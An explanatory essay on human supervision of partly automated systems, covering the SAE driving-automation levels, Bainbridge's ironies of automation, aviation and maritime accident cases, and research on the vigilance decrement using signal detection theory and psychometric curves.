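# Human supervision of partly automated systems, and why its results are hard to predict

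## What partial automation leaves for people to do

A driver on a motorway can switch on a system that keeps the car in its lane, holds a set speed and brakes when the vehicle ahead slows down. The driver's hands and feet then have little to do, but the driver must still watch the road for anything the sensors miss, watch the system for mistakes, judge whether the road and the weather suit it, and take the controls at once when something goes wrong, whether or not a warning has sounded. UNECE (2024), the United Nations commission that writes vehicle regulations for Europe and many other countries, says that drivers who use such systems remain responsible at all times and must "permanently monitor" both the surroundings and the system.

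In partial automation, a system carries out much of a task by itself while a person, the supervisor, remains responsible for watching and correcting it. Supervisors include drivers of partly automated cars, pilots with an autopilot engaged, clinicians who work with diagnostic software, and programmers who oversee AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction). The transition period is the time during which a machine does part of a task but nobody can yet safely leave it alone. In airliners, this period has lasted since before 1980. Supervision of this kind is a subject of human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people and machines work together.

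### The driving levels

The usual vocabulary for automation in cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It sorts driving systems into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation on any road a person could drive). The standard divides driving into subtasks: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The level depends on whether the driver or the system does each subtask, and on which of them deals with a failure.

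The motorway car is at Level 2. The system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to watch constantly and respond to the rest. PAVE (2026), an American group that educates the public about automated vehicles, tells Level 2 users in a chart that they are driving even with their feet off the pedals. They also cannot count on a warning. When a Level 2 system misses something beyond its design limits, SAE International does not class this as a system failure, because the equipment is working as intended and responding to what it misses is the driver's job.

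At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow traffic on a motorway, and the person may stop watching. The person must still respond to a request to take over, and the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing it. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures. If the conditions it needs end and nobody takes the wheel, it brings the car to a safe stop, so the person inside is a passenger and may be asleep.

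The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the kind of attention a person must give. A Level 3 user must be able to notice an alert, which SAE International compares to people hearing a fire alarm they haven't been monitoring. A Level 2 driver must already be watching, because the event that needs a response may come without a signal.

The levels describe the role that a designer expects a person to play, whatever the person actually does, so a driver who neglects the road is still the driver under the standard. This helps assign responsibility, but it leaves open whether people can do what the role demands. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaigning body, criticizes new United Nations rules on this point in its statement *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*. The rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel but keep them fully liable in law, and the council objects that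 people are poorly suited to watching for long periods and then intervening in a split second.

### The ironies of automation

That objection is more than forty years old. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how people come to hold such jobs in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and used "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what people would expect.

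Bainbridge argues that designers who see operators as unreliable and inefficient try to remove them from the system. But designers' own errors are a major source of trouble once a plant is running. Designers can also automate only what they know how to specify, which leaves the operator with what she called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Nobody chose these tasks to suit people's abilities, and the designers may not have thought much about how to support the person doing them.

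The operator's main remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call somebody more experienced.

Taking over from an automatic system is harder than ordinary manual control was. Something has usually gone wrong with the process, so the operator must take unusual actions with skills that have faded through disuse. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for how the process was behaving. An operator who has been monitoring an automatic system and must act quickly has to decide with far less information.

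In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge cited experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950 and wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm breaks. She doubted that the usual remedy, making operators keep a written log, would help much, because people can copy down numbers without taking in what they are.

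A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. Even an attentive operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster than a person and weighs more variables. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the task because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard to check the computer against. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

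Good automation can also hide faults. A controller that keeps correcting for a drifting temperature or pressure will hold the reading steady until it reaches the limit of what it can correct, and by then the fault may be beyond control. Lisanne Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She also suggested that the most successful systems may need the greatest spending on training, because operators who rarely intervene learn little from their daily work.

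The paper is five pages long and is mostly reasoning, supported by brief references to other people's experiments and to one unnamed plant where night-shift operators switched to manual control unless managers were present. It explains how supervision could fail but doesn't estimate how often it does. Its point about uncheckable decisions applies less to driving than to a chemical works, because any competent driver can see whether a car is in its lane. Its point about time applies more to driving. Bainbridge thought an operator could shut down a process by hand if it could safely wait several minutes, and that failures within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response. For failures in between, well-drilled reactions might give operators time, provided that they practised often on a realistic simulator. Drivers have drilled reactions, such as braking, but few ever practise on a simulator.

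### What people add, and how the argument has aged

In this account, the operator does whatever the designer could not automate. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, accept the ironies but give a more positive reason for keeping people. The job as people do it always differs from the designer's idea of it, because conditions change and nobody can anticipate them all. People handle the difference by varying what they do. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that no complex system would function without this variability, which engineers tend to treat as a defect to train or design away.

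In one example from the operating theatre, hospitals brought in new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass, but the anaesthetic teams could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on the screen as supplied. They worked out an elaborate set-up routine, repeated it before every operation, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. The equipment worked because the staff adjusted it each time. By contrast, pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know that its maker had added software that could push the nose down, so in two fatal accidents they had no chance to adapt to it.

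Hollnagel and Dekker also name an assumption that they think the 1983 paper left implicit, the substitution principle. This is the belief that a machine can take over one part of a person's job without changing the rest, which is true only where the parts do not interact. A car that steers itself changes what the driver looks at, how bored the driver gets and what the driver knows about the road at any moment, so the driver now has a different job, which nobody has designed as a whole.

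This reply is persuasive about why people remain but weaker on how well they do. It rests on cases, without counting how often improvisation rescues a system and how often it makes matters worse. A person who is there to handle the unforeseen also needs to understand the machine and the situation thoroughly, and a long spell of passive watching is a bad way to acquire that understanding.

Barry Strauch's 2017 paper, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, reuses the earlier paper's title and compares its argument with the accident record. Strauch had worked for the US National Transportation Safety Board and took part in several of the investigations he described. In one, the captain of a cruise ship gave its automatic navigation system the wrong sea state. When the ship began to wander, he and a colleague raised the limit on how sharply the system could steer, which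 silenced the alarms but made the wandering worse. They then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge. The mate saw turns he could not explain, so he switched off the automation and steered by hand, as operators learn to do. His corrections caused larger and larger swings until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Switching to manual control had made the situation more dangerous because the mate did not know what the automation had been doing or why.

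The warning about hidden faults also fits the case of a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the aircraft on course with steadily larger corrections until it could correct no further. It then disconnected, and the aircraft rolled into a spiral dive. The pilots recovered and landed, but investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor his instruments.

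Strauch was most troubled that crews made the same error over almost thirty years, even though airlines and regulators study accident reports closely. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, crews landing three different types of airliner relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong. In the first two cases, equipment had malfunctioned. In the third, the throttle had switched, as designed, to a mode that no longer controlled speed, and the airline did not know it could do this.

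He concluded that the ironies were unresolved and would probably stay so for as long as people had to stand by for failures, but he also reported that flying had become much safer. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were typical in the United States. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal airline crash had been in 2013. He credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. The two findings are compatible because accident reports are a good source on how supervision breaks down, but leave out the flights on which a machine prevented a human error or a pilot corrected a machine. The record supports the 1983 account of how things go wrong, but gives no reason to think that automation made flying more dangerous overall.

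### Why a very good machine may still need watching

Suppose a partly automated car would crash once every 5,000 miles, on average, if its driver never stepped in. At 60 miles an hour, that is about 83 hours of driving between interventions. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to step in two or three times. If each emergency gave the driver ten seconds to act, the driver would be needed for about 24 seconds in 200 hours of motorway driving, without warning. Such rare emergencies can hardly keep anyone alert, and a driver could easily go several months without one and decide that the system needs no help.

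Without supervision, though, this car would be dangerous. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion miles of driving, or one per 533,000 miles. Many crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the rate per vehicle is higher. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit organisation, estimates that 10.9 million vehicles were in those crashes, or about one for every 300,000 miles a vehicle travels. Including crashes not reported to the police raises its estimate to 23.3 million vehicles, or one per 141,000 miles. Even compared with this highest estimate of the human crash rate, the unsupervised car would crash 28 times as often as people do. Compared with the police-reported rate of one per 300,000 miles, it would crash 60 times as often.

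The comparison is rough. The American figures cover city streets as well as motorways, and they include drivers whom somebody else hit. In real life, many missed rescues would also end in a near miss. Even if only one in ten led to a crash, though, the unattended car would still crash almost three times as often as human drivers.

The next table repeats the calculation for worse and better machines, using a rate of one crash per 141,000 miles for human drivers and assuming that every missed rescue ends in a crash.

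| Miles between rescues | Rescues for a driver covering 12,000 miles a year | Crash rate with nobody watching, compared with human drivers | Share of rescues the supervisor must make to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24 a year | about 280 times | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | 2.4 a year | 28 times | 96% |
| 50,000 | one in about 4 years | 2.8 times | 65% |
| 141,000 | one in about 12 years | the same | none |

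The transition period covers everything above the bottom row, and most of the improvement takes place while the machine still needs a supervisor. The second and last columns have opposing effects. A better machine can work with a less dependable supervisor, but it also gives that supervisor less reason to pay attention. The crash rate of the two together is the rate at which rescues are needed multiplied by the share that the supervisor misses. If a driver misses 3% of the rescues in the 5,000-mile car, the pair crashes once in about 167,000 miles, slightly better than a person alone. If engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable, and the driver comes to trust it and misses 40%, the pair crashes once in 125,000 miles. The car is then a little more dangerous despite a large technical improvement. If the driver missed only 20%, the pair would crash once in 250,000 miles, and the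 improvement would have made the car safer. These percentages are made up, and only measurements of real supervisors can show which case is closer to the truth.

In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016), the design researcher Don Norman repeats an argument he had been making since 1990, that automation is most dangerous when the machine does nearly all of the job. The arithmetic shows how that could happen, but the airline record shows that it isn't inevitable. Norman's comparison of flying and driving suggests why cars may fare worse. Pilots are highly trained and at cruising height have miles of air below them, so they have minutes to work out what is wrong, whereas drivers have little training and sometimes only a fraction of a second.

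The driver on the motorway can therefore fail at several points. The driver may face the road and still not notice the stopped lorry ahead, or may choose not to check the road, seeing no reason to look up from a phone when the car has behaved well all month. Even a driver who has seen the danger may fail to take over, for lack of time, practice or a clear idea of what the car was doing. Drivers also adapt over weeks and months with the system, and someone who was careful on the first day may be a much worse supervisor, or a better one, by the hundredth.

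## What declines when people watch for rare events

The half-hour limit that Bainbridge quoted dates from the Second World War. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a commission to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their airborne radar, and how long a shift at the screen should last (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

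### The clock test

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face, one small step every second. Now and then it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report it. There were 12 double jumps in 20 minutes (Shalev, 2022, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*), so about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

Observers who watched for two hours without a break missed many more double jumps after the first half hour than during it, and they did not recover later in the watch. Observers who rested for 30 minutes after their first half hour did as well when they returned as they had at the start. Feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research.

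Two other versions of the test gave the observers something extra to attend to. In one, they watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply after an hour, when they received the only call, a message encouraging them to try harder. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned these observers to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference.

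The telephone message was also an appeal to try harder, so the two results look contradictory. Perhaps the call helped because it interrupted an uneventful hour, and its wording hardly mattered, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the interruption from that of the wording. It does show that people who knew exactly what to do, and had just heard that it was important, kept missing signals.

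A count of misses shows that performance got worse, but not why. An observer might miss a double jump because it had become harder to see, because he saw something but wasn't sure enough to report it, or because he wasn't paying attention. These failures need different remedies, and psychologists have argued for over sixty years about how much each contributes to the decline.

### Signal detection theory

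Suppose two operators watch the same radar screen for submarines. One reports every doubtful smudge, so she finds most of the submarines but raises many false alarms. The other reports only what he is sure of, so he raises few false alarms but misses more submarines. Their eyesight may be equally good. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well people can tell signals from background and how willing they are to report them.

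The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, such as the brightness of a spot. The amount varies even when there is nothing there, because the screen flickers and the observer's nervous system is noisy. Plotted on a graph, the evidence from non-signals forms a bell curve, and the evidence from real signals forms another of the same width, further to the right. The curves overlap, so some harmless flickers give stronger evidence of a submarine than some real submarines do. The observer chooses a level of evidence, the response criterion, and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. Reporting a real signal is a hit, and reporting a signal when there was none is a false alarm.

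Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks, and a higher value means a stricter observer. Both follow from two rates that an experimenter can count:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of signals that the observer reports. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-signals that the observer reports as signals. The function z converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 0.99 and z(2%) is about −2.05.

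For example, an observer might begin a watch with 84% hits and 2% false alarms. The z values are 0.99 and −2.05, so sensitivity (d′) is about 3.0 and the criterion (c) is 0.53. An hour later, hits have fallen to 69% and false alarms to 0.54%. The z values are now 0.50 and −2.55, so d′ is still about 3.0, but c has risen to 1.03. The observer still detects signals as well as before but now requires half a standard deviation more evidence before reporting one.

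Now suppose that the observer keeps the original criterion but, later in the watch, stops attending 18% of the time and makes no response during those lapses. Hits and false alarms both fall to 82% of their earlier rates. Hits again drop to 69%, but false alarms drop only to 1.6%, and d′ is about 2.6. By this measure, the observer has lost sensitivity, although the observer can still see a signal just as well while attending.

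The formula fails here because it holds only when every response, or failure to respond, comes from comparing evidence with a criterion. A stricter criterion removes most false alarms but only some hits, whereas lapses remove the same proportion of both. Lapses therefore leave more false alarms than a stricter criterion would, and in the formula this excess appears as poorer discrimination. For comparison, the table also shows a real loss of sensitivity with c held constant.

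| State of the observer | Hits | False alarms | Computed d′ | Computed c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 2% | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| Stricter criterion, same sensitivity | 69% | 0.54% | 3.0 | 1.03 |
| Lapses 18% of the time | 69% | 1.6% | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| Real loss of sensitivity, same c | 69% | 6% | 2.1 | 0.53 |

The last three rows show the same decline in hits. They differ in false alarms, but these are very rare. In 500 non-signal events, the stricter observer would raise about three false alarms and the lapsing observer about eight.

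### The dispute over sensitivity

Researchers first published vigilance studies based on these measures in 1963, and they disagreed immediately. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers adopt a stricter criterion as a watch goes on. But their evidence had a gap because, as Klein and Feltmate point out, the observers in that study did not show the usual fall in hits. Two years later, Broadbent and Gregory tested observers with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally slightly brighter. After each flash, observers said whether it was a signal and whether they were sure, and their d′ did not fall.

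Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reached the opposite conclusion using a clock hand that moved smoothly and sometimes paused for a fraction of a second. Their observers' d′ fell steadily. In Mackworth's follow-up, *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* (1965), one group detected 70% of the pauses in the first ten minutes of an hour and 44% in the last ten. Their false-alarm rate was 1.4% in both periods, so d′ fell from 2.7 to 2.0. If only the criterion had changed, false alarms should have dropped to about 0.2%.

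Lapses in responding could explain much of this seemingly strong evidence for a loss of sensitivity. If lapses had been just frequent enough to lower hits from 70% to 44%, false alarms would have fallen to 0.9% and the computed d′ to 2.2. Lapses alone would then produce roughly three-quarters of the apparent loss. Each person had only about 90 chances to raise a false alarm in ten minutes, so the choice between these explanations depends on about one mistaken report per person. Jerison and Pickett had suggested in 1963 that observers might be deciding whether to attend to the display at all, but most later work concentrated on sensitivity and criterion.

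Whether sensitivity (d′) declined seemed to depend on the speed of the task. Jane Mackworth found that d′ fell when flashes came quickly and held steady when they came slowly. She also compared the smoothly moving clock with the jumping clock of the wartime experiments, and d′ fell only with the smooth one. So the wartime experiments, the best-known demonstration of the vigilance decrement, may not have involved any loss of sensitivity.

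In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed a more exact rule, that sensitivity falls only when events come fast and the observer has to rely on memory. He tested it with sounds played at 15 or 30 a minute. Some listeners had to detect a tone inside a burst of noise, so each sound contained everything they needed. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of speed and task, but sensitivity fell only when the sounds came at 30 a minute and listeners had to remember the usual loudness.

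That rule was accepted until 1995, when Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity had declined in the great majority, including many slow tasks and tasks that made no demand on memory. The average loss was 0.71 on a standardised scale, which psychologists would call fairly large. For the next two decades, many researchers took this as good evidence that keeping watch reduces people's ability to tell signals from background.

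In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that much of this evidence was an artefact. Many modern vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. When observers become stricter, their hits fall, but their false alarms have almost no room to fall. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that a stricter criterion then looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the observer in the worked example had raised no false alarms in either period. Since z(0) is infinite, researchers substitute a small positive rate. If they use the same rate for both periods, the fall in hits from 84% to 69% lowers d′ by 0.5, whatever that rate is.

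Thomson and his colleagues tested the argument by having people pick out four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, the stream also included lures, animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers analysed all the responses together, but when they compared only the targets with the lures, they found that people had become stricter about responding and had not lost sensitivity.

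Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, objected to almost every part of this. They argued that the lures turned a choice between two kinds of event into a problem with three overlapping curves, for which the usual formulas do not work. They also argued that the many ordinary words between the lures might still have tired people out, and that judging the meaning of words is unlike detecting a faint change on a display, the task in most earlier vigilance studies. They added that a shortage of false alarms distorts the measured criterion as well as the measured sensitivity.

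This last point is correct, but it does not make the older evidence more reliable. If neither number is reliable when false alarms are near zero, studies with so few false alarms cannot show whether sensitivity fell or held steady.

Fraulini and colleagues also objected that the participants had done the task online, at a time and place they chose. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) raises the same worry, since an experimenter cannot know whether somebody is taking part in bed or during a lecture. Distractions at home could well increase the number of lapses. They matter less for the narrower question of whether sensitivity falls, provided the method can separate lapses from everything else.

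### Measuring lapses separately

Researchers cannot estimate sensitivity, criterion and lapses separately from just a hit rate and a false alarm rate. They can get the extra information they need by varying the strength of the signal. Plotting how often people report a signal against its strength gives an S-shaped line called a psychometric curve, which rises from a low rate for very weak signals to nearly 100% for very strong ones.

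Each possible change alters the curve in its own way. A stricter criterion shifts the whole curve to the right, because people need a stronger signal before they report it. Lower sensitivity makes the slope shallower. Lapses pull down the top, because a person whose mind is elsewhere will miss even an unmistakable signal, which no reasonable criterion would reject. The bottom of the curve rises if people sometimes guess "yes" during a lapse. In symbols, the chance of a "yes" to a stimulus of strength R is

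P(yes) = (1 − λ) × Φ[(R − κ)/τ] + λπ

where λ is the lapse rate, κ is the criterion on the scale of the stimulus and τ is the amount of noise in the observer's judgement, so that a larger τ means lower sensitivity. The guess rate π is the chance of saying "yes" during a lapse, and Φ is the reverse of z: it turns standard-deviation units back into a rate.

Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani applied this method to the vigilance dispute in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021). They tested 99 young adults on a visual task and compared the start of the watch with the end. They found evidence of all three changes: people became stricter, lapsed more often and lost some sensitivity.

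The first two findings have held up much better than the third. Spanish researchers applied the method to existing data from 553 people who had done a different task. Their commentary, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reports that the criterion and lapse rate changed but sensitivity did not. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants had lost accuracy because their memory of the standard they had to compare against faded, while their eyesight stayed as good as before. Parasuraman's result with the louder tones would fit that explanation.

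*Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) reports two online experiments in which 102 and 192 people judged whether the gap between two marks was wider than a set distance. Between the first and last four minutes, people adopted a stricter criterion for answering "yes", lapsed more and guessed "yes" less often. The data were inconclusive about whether sensitivity had changed. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication in which criterion shifts and lapses again accounted for most of the decline.

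*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a larger experiment, which tested 356 people under conditions meant to bring out any loss of sensitivity, with 40 judgements a minute and moving visual noise on the screen. It found decisive evidence against such a loss, and strong signs of a stricter criterion, more lapses and fewer "yes" guesses. The paper also reanalyses data from an earlier study and attributes the apparent loss of sensitivity there to a statistical model that did not suit the data.

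A simpler way to tell a strict observer from an absent one is to require an answer every time. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, showed people a stream of images, 10% of which stayed on screen slightly longer than the rest. People had to call every image short or long, so a failure to respond could be distinguished from a judgement that the image was short. Over blocks of about five minutes, they called fewer images long, whether or not the images were. Their criterion rose and d′ did not change. Missing answers also became more common, but they did not explain the change in criterion.

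Conventional measurements still produce large falls in sensitivity. In an 18-minute task described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, d′ fell by 1.09 on a standardised scale in people who got no feedback and by 0.40 in people who did. Feedback might have helped people keep perceiving the signals accurately or keep paying attention to the task, but a d′ calculated from hits and false alarms alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

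On balance, the evidence now favours a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses as the usual causes of the decline, but sensitivity may still fall in some kinds of watch. Klein and Feltmate think it would be unwarranted to reject that possibility entirely. Caution is also reasonable because the psychometric-curve studies cover only a few kinds of task and are short. The online experiments lasted minutes, while Norman Mackworth's observers watched for up to two hours. Shalev leaves open whether a decline over a few minutes is the same phenomenon as one over an hour.

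### Why rarity makes people reluctant

A stricter criterion can be a reasonable response to rare signals. Suppose an observer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If p is the share of events that are signals, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With d′ at 3 and signals making up half of all events, the best c is 0, and the observer catches 93% of them. If one event in ten is a signal, the best c is 0.73 and the observer catches 78%. At one in a hundred, the rate in Mackworth's clock test, the best c is 1.53, and the observer catches only 49%. The signals are just as visible in each case. But when non-signals outnumber signals by 99 to 1, a doubtful flicker is far more likely to be one of the many harmless events, and an observer who reports it will usually be wrong.

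People do become stricter about reporting signals when signals are rarer. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed observers a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger than the others. They varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2% to 36%. Where signals were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, which indicates a stricter criterion. The criterion rose a little further during the session, especially where signals were rarest, and d′ did not fall.

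This also suggests why the decline takes time. People start a watch without knowing how often signals will come, and they usually expect too many. As they learn the real rate, they cut back their reports to match it, which is called probability matching. Angus Craig examined 30 published studies and found that observers typically reported too many signals at first, then came closer to the true number. On this account, learning explains part of the vigilance decrement. According to Fraulini and colleagues, Craig blamed this on poor training, since people who already knew the true rate would have nothing to adjust.

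Being told how often signals will occur may affect detection less than experiencing that rate. Mackworth's danger-zone observers had been told to expect more signals, but they detected no more of them. The result might have been different if more signals had then arrived.

The best criterion also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If one event in a hundred is a signal and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion goes back to 0, and the observer should report anything that looks more like a signal than not. Driving is closer to this case, because touching the brake for a shadow usually does little harm, while failing to brake for a stopped lorry can kill. Most laboratory observers lose nothing by missing a signal, so they may be stricter than drivers are. But the emergencies a driver is waiting for, like those in the 5,000-mile car, are much rarer than one event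 in a hundred, which favours a stricter criterion. Laboratory data alone cannot show which of these differences matters more.

### How large the decline is

The size of the decline varies greatly between tasks. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley found almost no decline in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They asked online participants to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds the screen showed four three-digit numbers, each representing the activity on one server. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity averaged 510, both with a standard deviation of 20. Participants had to press a key if the four numbers together looked malicious. One set in five was malicious. The highest possible d′ was 1 for someone who used only one of the numbers and 2 for someone who averaged all four.

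The researchers analysed the results of 180 people over 12 minutes. Between the first and last four minutes, both hits and false alarms fell by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. The underlying model showed more change, with the lapse rate rising from about 5% to 7% and people who had lapsed becoming less likely to guess "malicious". Their averaging became more accurate, perhaps through practice, which partly offset the decline. Their criterion did not shift. The instructions had told them to compare the average with 500, and a number is easier to remember than how bright a flash should be.

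Other tasks with digits have given much worse results. Gyles and her colleagues cite one in which at most 2% of events were signals, and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. In another, where at most 10% of events were signals, the hit rate fell by ten points or more over 40 minutes in several versions of the task. The tasks differed in other ways too, so rarity may be only part of the reason. Still, performance does not decline at a standard rate, so the decline in one task is a poor predictor of the decline in another.

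Even the small change in lapses may matter for a supervisor. In the network task, the estimated lapse and guess rates imply that people would have missed about 1.5% of unmistakable attacks at the start and about twice as many, 3%, at the end. The 500-mile car in the earlier table needs a driver who makes 99.6% of the rescues, so a miss rate of 3% would be far too high.

These figures do not apply directly to driving, because the signals in these experiments disappear within a second or two, while a stopped lorry stays in view and looks larger as the driver approaches. Broadbent reviewed the field in 1971 and concluded that detections do not decline if the signal remains until somebody notices it. A driver whose mind wanders for one second loses a tenth of the time available in a ten-second emergency, but half of it in a two-second one.

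## Competing explanations of why attention drifts

A driver who has supervised a partly automated car for 40 minutes is more likely to miss something than one who has just switched the system on. Learning how rare hazards are could make the driver wait for stronger evidence before reacting, but it does not explain why attention lapses more often over time. Psychologists disagree about the cause, and their four main explanations are that the driver is tired, is bored, is distracted, or no longer finds the task worth the effort.

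### Four explanations

According to resource depletion theory, attention drifts because watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity faster than it can recover. The observer has to judge every event, hold back responses to the harmless ones and stay ready for something that may never happen. The theory predicts that a driver will miss more and more hazards, that the decline will be steeper where the road is harder to monitor, and that rest is the best cure.

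The theory's weak point is that "capacity" is vague. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one more concrete version, in which active brain cells run short of glucose and the brain draws on stored fuel only when the task seems worth it. That could explain why a tired observer can briefly recover, but researchers have not established that fuel shortages cause the decline.

Underload theories start from the opposite idea, that watching a machine that works well is dull. With almost nothing to respond to, the driver becomes less alert and carries on mindlessly, looking at the road but taking little in. The driver still has the capacity to watch, but the task doesn't use it. If this is right, giving the driver more to do should help.

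A third explanation is mind wandering. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek, who also challenged the evidence for a loss of sensitivity, proposed in 2015 that a person's total capacity stays constant during a watch. In their account, the mind wanders by default, and wandering uses the same capacity as the task. Executive control, the ability to keep one's attention on a goal, balances the two. As control weakens, thoughts about work or dinner take up more of that capacity, so mind wandering and missed hazards should increase together. Thomson and his colleagues suggest that control weakens because people adopt less effortful strategies once they find that targets are rare. Hemmerich and colleagues consider this part of the theory rather abstract.

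The opportunity-cost account, which Robert Kurzban and colleagues put forward in 2013, treats attention as a choice, though not always a conscious one. People can do only a few things at once, so attending to one task means giving up others. *Inattention over time-on-task* (Drody, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) explains that the value of continuing a task usually falls over time, while the value of switching to something else rises. People experience this change as boredom. A driver's attention should therefore drift sooner when a phone is within reach, and later when the driver has a strong reason to watch.

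The explanations make different predictions about what happens when somebody changes the task.

| Explanation | Effect of a small extra task | Effect of a reward or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Steeper decline | Better performance throughout, but an equally steep decline |
| Underload | Smaller decline | Smaller decline, if it makes the task more engaging |
| Failing executive control | Smaller decline if it interrupts mind wandering, steeper if it takes up much capacity | Smaller decline, if it helps people keep to their goal |
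| Opportunity cost | Depends on whether it makes the watch more worthwhile | Smaller decline |

Depletion and simple underload make the clearest predictions, so they are the easiest to refute. A fair test has to follow performance over time, because almost any theory would predict that people miss more hazards in a harder task, even in the first minute. Depletion theory also predicts that the gap between hard and easy tasks will widen as the watch goes on.

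### Harder monitoring in a simulated car

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee and colleagues tested for a vigilance decrement in partly automated driving. Participants watched for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself. The share of hazards they detected fell steeply during the drive, and their reactions slowed. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful, which fits the depletion theory better than the idea that their attention drifted because they had too little to do.

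In a follow-up, the same group varied the difficulty of the monitoring. Sixty drivers travelled at 60 miles an hour along a straight, foggy road, past vehicles waiting at junctions. About one vehicle in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. A vehicle appeared every two seconds for some drivers and every four for others. The vehicles either alternated between left and right or appeared on an unpredictable side. Each was visible for a third of a second.

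Drivers missed more hazards when vehicles came faster and when the drivers could not predict which side a hazard would be on. The researchers concluded that overload was the likely cause of the vigilance decrement, but they had weak evidence for depletion theory's crucial prediction, that detection declines more when the task is harder. Between the first and last ten minutes, detections fell by 20% in the hardest version and by 6% in the easiest. However, with only 15 drivers in each version, this difference was not statistically significant. In the slower versions, each ten-minute period contained only eight hazards, so one extra miss lowered a driver's score by 12.5 percentage points.

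The follow-up also reported a fall in sensitivity, which supporters of depletion theory have long treated as a sign of exhausted capacity. But the researchers calculated sensitivity from hits and false alarms alone, so lapses may explain part of the fall. Hazards were also almost twice as common in the practice drive as in the main one, so participants may have missed some hazards because they were adjusting to the real rate, as Craig described.

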